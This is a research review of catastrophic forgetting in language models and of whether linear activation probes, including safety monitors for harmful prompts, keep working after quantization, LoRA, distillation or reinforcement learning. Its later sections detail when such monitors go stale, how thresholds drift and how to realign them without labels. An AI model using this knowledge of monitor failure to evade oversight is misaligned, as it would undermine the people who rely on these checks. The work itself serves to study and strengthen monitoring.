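Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, studied how fine-tuning degrades the generally useful representations of a pretrained model. They measured this with linear probes rather than the distance between old and new activations, because adding a constant to every activation changes the distance without losing any information. After fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of sentences, they trained it on three other tasks in turn and refitted a sentiment probe after each. The probes' performance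 declined over the sequence. The experiment measured only the representation, so it doesn't show whether the model's own sentiment predictions degraded more than the probes did.

One remedy adds slight random noise to the model's input and penalises any change in its predictions. With this penalty, the sentiment probes varied much less. The penalty compares the current model only with itself, so at best it indirectly limits drift from the old representation.

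Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's accuracy on its first text-classification task could fall almost to zero after it learned others, but that replaying 100 old examples after every 10,000 new ones largely prevented this. With 32 examples per batch, 100 examples take only four training steps, and Tao and colleagues doubted that four steps could teach BERT a task it had completely lost.

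One study trained BERT in sequence, without replay, on five datasets of 115,000 examples each: news articles, encyclopaedia entries, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions. It then froze BERT and fitted a new linear classifier for each task. Averaged over the tasks, these classifiers scored between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order of training, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the tasks together.

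This average slightly overstates how well BERT retains old tasks. It includes the last task BERT learned, which it had no time to forget, and the two sets of reviews share the same labels, so training on one refreshes the other. Tao and colleagues also probed each task before BERT had trained on it, which shows how much pretraining alone provides. But they had no equivalent of Hess and colleagues' exclusion baseline, so some of the accuracy on an old task could come from training on later tasks.

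A second experiment measured both outputs and representations. BERT learned four question-answering tasks in turn, marking the start and end of the answer in a passage. New probes scored far higher on the earlier tasks than the model did with its readout at the time.

### Confusion between tasks

BERT's own head had to choose among all 33 classes in the five datasets, while each new probe only had to separate the classes of one task. The probes therefore did better partly because their classification problem was easier and partly because they were a better readout.

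To study the difference, Tao and colleagues enclosed the activation vectors of each class in the narrowest possible cone. They could use cones because their classification head has no bias terms, so its prediction depends only on a vector's direction. After training without replay, cones overlapped only between classes from different tasks.

Suppose, for example, that one-star reviews and sports articles both end up at (1, 0), while five-star reviews and business articles both end up at (0, 1). A probe for reviews and a separate probe for news each make no mistakes, but no classifier that uses only these vectors can tell a one-star review from a sports article. Refitting a probe for each task separately therefore can't detect that the representation has lost a distinction the shared head needs. Real cones can overlap without their points coinciding, so the actual loss may be smaller.

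### Linguistic knowledge from pretraining

Fine-tuning can also degrade what a model learned during pretraining. In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained four encoders on four or six classification tasks in six orders. They measured performance by comparing each model's accuracy on a newly learned task with the accuracy of the original pretrained model fine-tuned on that task alone.

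To measure representation forgetting, they refitted probes on the last layer after each task and compared their accuracy with that of probes on the original model. Four tests covered syntax, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and three covered meaning, such as whether two sentences were paraphrases. The probes were small nonlinear networks, so they could use information that a linear probe would miss. The table gives the range over the six task orders, with the drop in probe accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

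| Model | Accuracy lost on new tasks | Loss on syntactic probes | Loss on semantic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.4 to 0.9 points | 3% to 7% | −1% to 2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.8 to 1.7 points | 13% to 19% | 9% to 11% |
| ALBERT | 0.8 to 3.3 points | 12% to 22% | 7% to 13% |
| RoBERTa | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 17% to 20% | 8% to 11% |

BERT kept its linguistic knowledge much better than the other three models, so it may be an unusually favourable case. RoBERTa lost almost a fifth of its accuracy on the syntactic probes, yet it learned new tasks nearly as well as before.

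The table shows losses measured at the last layer. The researchers probed all 12 layers of BERT and found most of the change in layers 6 to 12. Information partly lost from the last layer might therefore still be available in lower layers.

The effect also depended on the task. Training BERT to classify Yahoo questions by topic and Yelp reviews by sentiment lowered its scores on all seven linguistic tests. Training it on grammatical acceptability (judging whether a sentence is well formed) raised the scores again, in some cases above those of the original BERT. When BERT learned grammatical acceptability first, the gains faded over the next three tasks.

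The models retained knowledge of some fine-tuning tasks better than others. A probe for Yahoo topics still did better than on the original BERT after the model had trained on Yelp reviews, but did worse after the model had also trained on grammatical acceptability. When the task order was reversed, a probe for grammatical acceptability did better than on the original BERT after each of the three later tasks.

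### Abilities that return with a different prompt

One can test whether a language model has lost an ability by changing the prompt, without fitting any new parameters. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that fine-tuning distorts a model's implicit inference of which task a prompt calls for, rather than erasing its capabilities. On this account, a different prompt can recover an ability that seems lost.

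Later work gives this idea some support. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which attributed most of the decline after sequential fine-tuning to a weaker ability to follow instructions. It also describes how Li and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models often fail problems they could solve at an earlier checkpoint.

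Harmon and colleagues found that models that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a chat-style prompt and no examples, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples showing the expected format. Some of the code models answered a question about American presidents and then carried on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract.

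Recovery by prompting shows that the model's parameters still hold the ability. It doesn't show that the activations for the original prompt contain the answer, because a new prompt produces different activations. A probe on the original prompt could fail even though a better prompt would have worked. The same limit applies to the facts that Zheng and colleagues recovered by retraining.

### Continued pretraining on code and mathematics

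Harmon and colleagues also measured how much general knowledge models lose during continued pretraining. They compared Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, with Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, versions trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. The tests came from a set of 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks and measured only the models' outputs.

An average score can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it, and called this forgetting. Backward transfer is the number of questions that went from wrong to right. They adjusted both figures for lucky guesses and estimated how many answers the model really knew. In the next table, all the columns except the last give percentages of all questions.

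| Qwen2.5-Coder size | Known before | Known after | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Forgetting as a share of what it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.9 | 48.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13% |
| 7 billion | 60.4 | 57.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13% |
| 14 billion | 71.8 | 66.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 74.6 | 72.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9% |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. The last column supports this, but the raw figure rises with size up to 14 billion parameters before it falls. The subject of the new corpus mattered more than model size. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics forgot 12.9% of the questions, with the largest losses in the liberal arts, while the code model of the same size forgot 7.6%.

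#### The correction for guessing

Some of this forgetting may be noise. Let $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ be the model's accuracy before and after the training, on questions with $k$ options. The correction subtracts

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

from the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong. The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by luck, and the second is its error rate afterwards. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and no answer improves, the correction is 2 points and forgetting comes to 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

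The correction is too small under its own assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Suppose a model knows 73% of the answers, guesses the rest and scores 80%. If it doesn't change but guesses again on a second test, 5% of the questions will go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so the model seems to have forgotten 3.7%. The formula removes too little because it uses the error rate over all questions, but a model is much more likely to miss a question it had only guessed.

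Real models seem less noisy than this, perhaps because they tend to repeat their mistakes. Harmon and colleagues measured 1.3% forgetting in INTELLECT-2, which they suspect had barely changed from its starting model. The code models' figures are several times larger, so they probably include real losses. Testing one unchanged model twice would give a better estimate of the noise.

#### Formats and other kinds of training

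After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model newly failed 8.2% of the questions and newly answered 11.0% correctly. The largest gains were in mathematics, and Harmon and colleagues think they mostly reflect easier access to what the model already knew. A model of the same size trained on reasoning about code newly failed 17.7%. It sometimes put its answers inside Python code, or gave a number where the test expected a letter, and a scorer marks such answers wrong whether or not the model knows the right one.

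Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. They also summarise two earlier studies of continued pretraining. Yıldız and colleagues found that most models kept improving and only Llama 2 models got worse. Li and Lee found a loss of some abilities and some alignment in models that had already learned to follow instructions safely.

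#### Whether mostly the readout is damaged

These output measurements can't establish that continued pretraining mostly damages the readout. The format failures fit that claim, since a model that writes the right answer in the wrong place still has the answer. But a model would answer wrongly whether a fact was erased or only inaccessible, and no probe distinguished the two cases.

Among the experiments that measured activations, the one on the small English-French model is closest to continued pretraining. The model's activations lost information about French soon after it stopped producing French text. The optimistic results for BERT's classification tasks therefore may not hold for a model that has been trained on a very large new corpus.

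A direct test would choose subjects on which Qwen2.5-Coder answers worse than Qwen2.5, fit the same probes to several middle layers of both models, and compare the drop in probe accuracy with the drop in correct answers. It would also need questions whose answers can't be learned from the code corpus, so that a high probe score couldn't come from the new training.

### Spare capacity and text that the model generates itself

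A model might also lose old information because it has no room for new information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this by varying how much a model had learned before further training. They defined forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and measured only outputs.

By some estimates, a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained a model of this size on a mixture of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. When the first phase used 20 tokens per parameter, the model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but when it used about 17,000, any improvement in Spanish came with worse English.

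Both results depended on a penalty for forgetting. Marek and colleagues minimised

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original and updated models give to each next token. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models agree. LwF applies a similar penalty on the new task's data, whereas this one works on text like the old data.

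The penalty can be used without the old data, because a language model can generate text to replace it. In one experiment, a model with 205 million parameters was trained on general web text and then on mathematical text. The penalty nearly removed the forgetting, and text the model generated worked about as well as real text from the first phase. LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, learned less about the new data than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

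The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open instruction-following model with about 1 billion parameters. The model generated passages like those in its original training data when given only the token that marks the start of a text. The researchers then trained it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. With the penalty, its average score on three tests of general knowledge hardly fell.

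Replay without the penalty was less reliable. When the researchers trained the Llama model to predict text from another model's pretraining corpus, it forgot more than it did without replay. They suggest that predicting an unfamiliar corpus is a new task, whereas the penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions.

A lower learning rate $\eta$ also reduced forgetting, but the model then needed proportionally more steps to learn the new data. This fits the random drift that Luo, Lee and colleagues proposed in their grammar experiments. If the number of steps grows as $1/\eta$, a random walk covers a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{1/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta}$, so a lower rate causes less drift for the same amount of learning. Marek and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that lowering the rate brought diminishing returns, and that replay allowed fast training without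 much forgetting.

The capacity result gives reason to expect real erasure in some models. If a model is full, learning something new must displace something old, which no change of readout can recover. Marek and colleagues suggest that small models trained for a very long time, which take little compute to run, are most at risk. But their experiments don't show which layers lose the information. The penalty also doesn't keep the middle layers fixed, so a probe trained on their old representations could still fail.

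### Outputs kept while the representation degrades

Most of the experiments so far looked for representations that keep information about a task after the model's outputs get worse at it. The reverse can also happen in a middle layer, where a probe may fail at a task the model still does well because the model can use information from other tokens. If a linear probe reads the layer that feeds a linear head, it can't do worse than the model's outputs, apart from fitting error, because the head is itself a linear classifier on those activations and the best possible probe does at least as well.

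Luo, Yang and colleagues found something close to the reverse with replay, which improved BERT's answers on old tasks while its representation lost more of the syntax and meaning it had learned in pretraining. Replaying stored examples raised BERT's average accuracy on all its tasks at the end of a sequence from about 50%, without any protection, to about 68%. But the linguistic probes did worse than after plain fine-tuning. The reversal isn't strict, because the outputs and the probes tested different knowledge. A penalty on changes in the representation preserved the linguistic knowledge better, but the model then learned new tasks less well.

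In one example, BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 83.6% to 81.1% with replay, although a two-dimensional plot showed that its activations had moved a long way. Such movement doesn't necessarily make the representation worse, but it could still make a probe trained on the earlier activations fail.

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a pretrained robot policy, which is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned it on four suites of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and mixed stored examples of old tasks into the training. They tested it on the original scenes and on altered versions, for example with different lighting, camera angles or wording. The table gives the average drop in the success rate on old tasks, on a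 scale from 0 to 1, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Task suite | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

The policy kept almost all of its skill on the scenes it had practised but lost much of its ability to handle altered ones. Its activations, compared using CKA, also changed little on the original scenes and more on the altered ones. Outputs and representations therefore degraded together, mainly on unfamiliar inputs, so this isn't a case of good outputs from a degraded representation. The result does show that a test limited to inputs like the replayed examples can miss most of the forgetting.

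Ruiz and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling. Probes fitted on original scenes usually did very badly on altered scenes, but probes fitted on the altered scenes recovered part of the information. They interpret this as misalignment, meaning that the policy still encodes the positions, but in a way that a readout trained on original scenes can't use.

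But each of these comparisons used two kinds of scene at a single checkpoint, and the probes transferred poorly at almost every checkpoint. Some of the mismatch may therefore have existed as soon as the policy learned each task. The experiments also used only one model, with one training run per suite.

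## Old probes applied to updated models

People who run safety monitors rarely refit them after every change to the model. They usually have a probe fitted to an earlier version, a threshold, and no labelled data from the new version. Four studies from 2026 recreated this situation with language models by fitting a probe, changing the model and applying the probe unchanged. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, the old probes' performance fell almost to chance, while in another the probes worked about as well as before on all eight updated models.

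### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared the widest range of updates, using two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Linear probes used the activations at the last prompt token in layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The four tasks were to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them ("refusal-compliance"). Each task had at most 1,000 examples, with 70% used for training.

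Some updates only quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA to train a small add-on to the model on general instructions, on refusing unsafe requests, or on removing personal information from text. QLoRA trains the same kind of add-on for a quantized model.

Each combination of model, probe, layer, update and training subsample gave one result, for a total of 2,520. Duan scored the probes by AUROC, counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and treated a probe scoring below 0.70 as unusable.

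| Update | Results | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Merging the LoRA parameters into the model's weights made almost no difference, and the large drops occurred in nearly the same combinations. The drops therefore come from the change in the weights, not from how the model runs.

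These percentages look more precise than they are. The 720 LoRA results come from only six sets of LoRA parameters, three for each model, so many of them are closely related. QLoRA training also used only safety data, while the LoRA row averages over three datasets. The averages therefore can't separate the effect of quantization from the effect of the safety data, so they can't establish Duan's conclusion that fine-tuning a quantized model is riskier.

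#### Which probes went stale

The probes differed greatly in how often they failed. This table covers all the updates, including quantization:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
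| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature of the text, which the model may encode along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model on text containing personal information. But training on a concept doesn't always degrade its probe, since training the model to refuse left the refusal probe comparatively stable.

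The starting scores suggest another explanation, because the probes failed in exactly the reverse order of their original AUROC. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the centres lie $d'$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an update shrinks $d'$ by 30% for every probe, the refusal probe falls from 0.993 to 0.957 and the personal-information probe from 0.848 to 0.764. Only the personal-information probe would count as a big drop, although both lost the same share of their separation. Part of the sevenfold difference in fragility could therefore come from how well each probe worked to begin with.

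Refitting the probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in the 42 combinations that Duan checked. Nearly all of the loss in those cases came from readout misalignment rather than representation forgetting.

#### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict each probe's drop before testing it on the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original scores and properties of the original activations, such as the distance between the class means. Duan compared them with lookup tables of average drops in similar combinations. Duan scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual drops have the same order.

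When the test updates came from a family missing from the training data, the learned predictor reached 0.72 and the best lookup table 0.58. When the test results came from a model missing from the training data, the predictor reached 0.67 and the best table 0.64. Duan had required an improvement of 0.05, so the predictor failed the second test, which matters most to someone with a new model.

The test on unseen families was also easier than it sounds, because LoRA and merged LoRA counted as separate families. Withholding one left nearly identical results from the other in the training data. Such a predictor could still help decide which probes to check first, but it needs labelled results from earlier updates.

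### How a probe can survive a rotation

Old probes did much better in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four pretrained models and applied them to two successors of each. One is the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model, a process called distillation.

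The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both classes contain alarming words such as "kill", which can refer to killing a Python process or killing a person. Each probe used activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, at a layer chosen for how well it separated the training prompts. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing similarly worded prompts, and tested the probes on each group after fitting them to the other seven.

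To measure rotation, Tsatsos computed the vector from the mean activation on safe prompts to the mean activation on unsafe prompts in both the old and new models, then calculated the angle between the two vectors.

| Pretrained model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe, old model | Old probe, successor | Refitted probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
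| | chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The vector between two class means can rotate by about 30 degrees without harming an old probe. Suppose the class means in the old model differ by (2, 0), each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Its AUROC is 0.921. Further training then separates the classes along the second coordinate too, so that the means differ by (2, 1.2). The vector between the means has turned by 31 degrees, but the first coordinate separates the classes as well as before, so the old probe still scores 0.921.

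A refitted probe can use both coordinates, and its AUROC is 0.950. The old probe separates the classes as well as before, but that is now only $\cos 31° = 86\%$ of the separation available. In this case the angle shows how much a new probe could gain. Real successors partly fit this picture. In all eight, a refitted probe scored higher than the old probe had on the old model, by between 0.003 and 0.052.

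Rotation alone lowers AUROC only slightly at such angles. If the vector had turned by 31 degrees without growing longer, the old probe in the example would have scored 0.887, a loss of 0.034. The loss is small because the cosine of the angle falls slowly at first, and an AUROC near 0.9 is not very sensitive to small changes in separation.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that refitted probes found, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't use. The analysis is exploratory and covers four models.

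Rotation was also common. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts during distillation. A 30-degree rotation after an update is therefore weak evidence about whether the probe still works.

The evidence doesn't rule out moderate losses. The 95% interval for the Qwen2.5-Math distillation includes falls as large as 0.045, and Tsatsos considers the intervals too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training prompts.

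### Probes on a model that keeps training

Old probes did far worse in Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. When the model kept training, their performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps for all three random seeds. Dingeto ran this test on ordinary probes to support the paper's main proposal, which is to train a language model together with extra linear heads so that chosen information stays decodable.

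The paper doesn't identify the network used in this test, but the three seeds match its small models, which are transformers with 8 layers and 256 activations per layer. Dingeto trained these from scratch on 120,000 stories generated from a template, and probed layer 4 for details such as which of 20 names a character had. The main experiments on these models lasted 3,000 steps, so 1,500 more steps is probably a lot of training for them.

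An affine map fitted without labels to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Dingeto also tested restricted maps to see what kind was necessary. Maps limited to one or four directions (rank 1 or 4) recovered almost nothing. A rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, much as it closed about half of the gap in Anthes and colleagues' image networks. Restoring nearly all the performance required a map of rank 16 to 64 that could also stretch or shear the activations.

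Only some of the nine cases involve an update. Dingeto also applied probes between networks trained from different random seeds, which gives six ordered pairs, so the nine cases are presumably these six pairs and the three networks that kept training. The comparison of restricted maps used two pairs with different seeds and only one updated network. An affine map also worked between separately trained networks, which can't have retained anything from each other. Its success therefore shows that both networks encode the same information, but not that one network kept it throughout further training.

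#### Information that a refitted probe can't recover

Dingeto found real representation forgetting in a different experiment. Dingeto used the extra heads to train Pythia-160M, a small language model, to keep two kinds of information decodable at layer 6: whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which of these words was eight tokens back. Dingeto then removed the heads, trained the model for 2,000 steps on 131 million tokens of web text, and refitted the probes during this training. The table compares this model with one that never had the heads. It gives the AUROC for one of two groups of words, and the other group followed the same pattern.

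| Further steps | Recent words, AUROC, with earlier heads | Recent words, AUROC, never had heads | Word eight tokens back, accuracy, with earlier heads | Word eight tokens back, accuracy, never had heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 | 99.1% | 11.5% |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 16.9% | 13.6% |

In Dingeto's experiment, which ran each condition once, most of the advantage from the heads was gone after 250 steps. It faded just as much when the new text came from the same collection as the original training text, so a change of topic wasn't the cause. The model that never had the heads barely changed, which suggests that training on ordinary text prediction maintains only as much of this information as prediction requires. Hess and colleagues' image networks similarly lost information that only an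 old task had required.

#### A reward for writing code

Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, through reinforcement learning with a reward for coding tasks. Their probe used the activations at the end of the question to decode which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe ended at 0.792.

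The old probe's loss of 0.150 divides into 0.072 of representation forgetting and 0.078 of readout misalignment. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating these parts as information loss and rotation. The 0.072 may overstate the information lost, because a refitted linear probe can miss information that is still there. The 0.078 could come from a rotation, shift or stretch of the representations.

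The paper also reports that a refitted probe showed no detectable trend over the same kind of training. Its statistics are inconsistent, though. The p-value for the old probe's steady decline, 0.0004, requires at least seven checkpoints, but the paper describes only five intermediate ones for this model. The result is better evidence that a gap exists between the old and refitted probes than of the gap's exact size.

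### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in more than the update:

| Study | Update | What the probe uses | Score | Result for the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization, LoRA, QLoRA | Last prompt token, six fixed layers | AUROC | Hardly changed after quantization; often stale after fine-tuning |
| Tsatsos | Distillation, instruction tuning | Average of last eight tokens, best layer | AUROC | Changed by −0.011 to +0.027 |
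| Dingeto | Continued training | One token, a middle layer | Accuracy | Near chance |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Reinforcement learning on code | Last token of the question | Accuracy | 0.864 to 0.714 |

#### The kind and length of training

Quantization is safe for old probes because it is meant to keep the model's computation the same. The type of update explains less about whether probes survive fine-tuning. DeepSeek's distillation was a far heavier intervention than LoRA usually is, yet Tsatsos found that probes survived it. Shire and Kim studied fixed-threshold probes for harmful prompts, using LoRA of the same rank as Duan. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, none of their nine fine-tuned models met Duan's criteria for staleness on average.

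More training doesn't necessarily do more damage to an old probe. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets, the choice of dataset mattered more than the number of steps. They measured the share of harmless prompts that the old probe flagged, against a target of 1%. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the share in the worst layer was 21 times the target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. With general instructions, it was only 1.6 and 1.4 times the target.

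The effect of reinforcement learning also varies. In each model family, Tsatsos examined one model trained by reinforcement learning alone. These models' activations had barely moved, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals, and the old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Because the activations changed so little, these results don't test whether a probe survives a substantial change, and they don't contradict the decline that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured.

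#### The concept

Harmfulness, like tone, is a broad concept that a model probably keeps using through most training on text. The name in a generated story and the item paired with a name in a prompt are much more specific. The studies with the largest losses used these specific targets, which fits the idea that narrow information is more fragile. But their probes also chose among up to 20 or 25 possible answers and were scored on accuracy, so the type of concept isn't the only difference.

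Tsatsos reports that, on new prompts, the broad probes often flagged harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, so part of what survived was a detector for alarming wording.

#### The layer and the token

Duan counted every tested layer, including those where a probe's owner wouldn't place it. In the main comparison by Shire and Kim, AUROC barely changed at each probe's selected layer but fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. Choosing a good layer may therefore protect a probe. Layer choice can't fully explain the differences between studies, though, because Tsatsos also tested a simple classifier at every layer and the largest average loss was 0.030.

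The choice of token the probe reads may matter as well. With a chat model, the last token of the formatted prompt usually belongs to the template that cues the model to answer. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers, so it may move the activations at that token more than it moves an average over the words of the request. This could explain why Duan's results differ from those of the other two studies of harmful prompts, but none of the three tests the effect of the token separately.

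#### Ranking examples or applying a threshold

A monitor needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't test. Suppose harmless prompts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update changes every score $s$ to $1.3s + 0.5$, the share flagged becomes

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33 - 0.5}{1.3}\right) \approx 8\%.$$

The AUROC stays the same. The shift alone would have raised the share to 3.4%, and the stretch alone to 3.7%. Shire and Kim predicted changes in the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation in the same way, and their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Predictions using only the shift were that close in 73%.

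The error can also go the other way. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught at its fixed threshold fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

The same problem appears in Tsatsos's study, where the probes transferred best. Tsatsos applied the old probes at their default threshold to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the pretrained models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although the AUROC stayed nearly the same. In Duan's experiments, the median AUROC of the high-stakes probe fell by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

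In many of these experiments, the old probe therefore still ranks inputs well after the update, but in many of the same experiments its threshold no longer works. Accuracy over many classes is similarly sensitive, because a shift that raises one class's score for every input can change which class scores highest.

### Changed inputs and changed models

A probe can also fail when the model stays exactly as it was, because it receives a different kind of input. To separate this from the effect of an update, one needs the old model's scores on the new inputs. If $S(m, x)$ is the probe's score on model $m$ with inputs $x$, then

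$$S(m', x') - S(m, x) = \underbrace{S(m, x') - S(m, x)}_{\text{change of inputs}} + \underbrace{S(m', x') - S(m, x')}_{\text{change of model}}.$$

All these scores come from Tsatsos. The probes were trained only on XSTest, and the new inputs came from OR-Bench, a public benchmark with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

| Pretrained model | XSTest, original | XSTest, distilled | OR-Bench, original | OR-Bench, distilled |
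|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.702 | 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.840 | 0.825 |

For Llama, switching the inputs from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered the probe's score by 0.239, and switching from the original model to the distilled one then raised it by 0.042. In all four model families, changing the inputs did much more harm than distillation. Someone who compared the original model on XSTest with the distilled model on OR-Bench would wrongly attribute the drop to distillation.

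Thresholds transferred between the datasets even less well. On the unchanged pretrained models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

An update often changes both the model's weights and its inputs. A new release may add a default system message, which puts text before the user's words. In three such pairs of models, Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of the new format from that of the new weights. A monitor that examines the model's responses also gets different inputs whenever the updated model writes differently.

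### Realigning an old probe without labels

Repairing a probe without labels uses the alignment maps described earlier for image models. It takes the following steps:

1. Collect unlabelled prompts that resemble the ones the probe will have to judge.
2. Run each prompt through both models, and record the activations $h_i$ of the old model and $h'_i$ of the new one, at the probe's layer and token.
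3. Find the matrix $A$ and offset $b$ that minimise $\sum_i \|A h'_i + b - h_i\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|_F^2$. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the map stable when prompts are scarce.
4. Replace the old score $w \cdot h + c$ with $w \cdot (Ah' + b) + c$, which is a linear probe on the new activations with weights $A^\top w$.
5. Check the map on prompts left out of the fitting, and set the threshold again on harmless prompts.

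The method needs the old model or its stored activations for the same prompts. The same map can be used for every probe at a given layer. Duan describes a map of this kind but doesn't say how to fit it. Shire and Kim tried two versions, the penalised one and a rotation.

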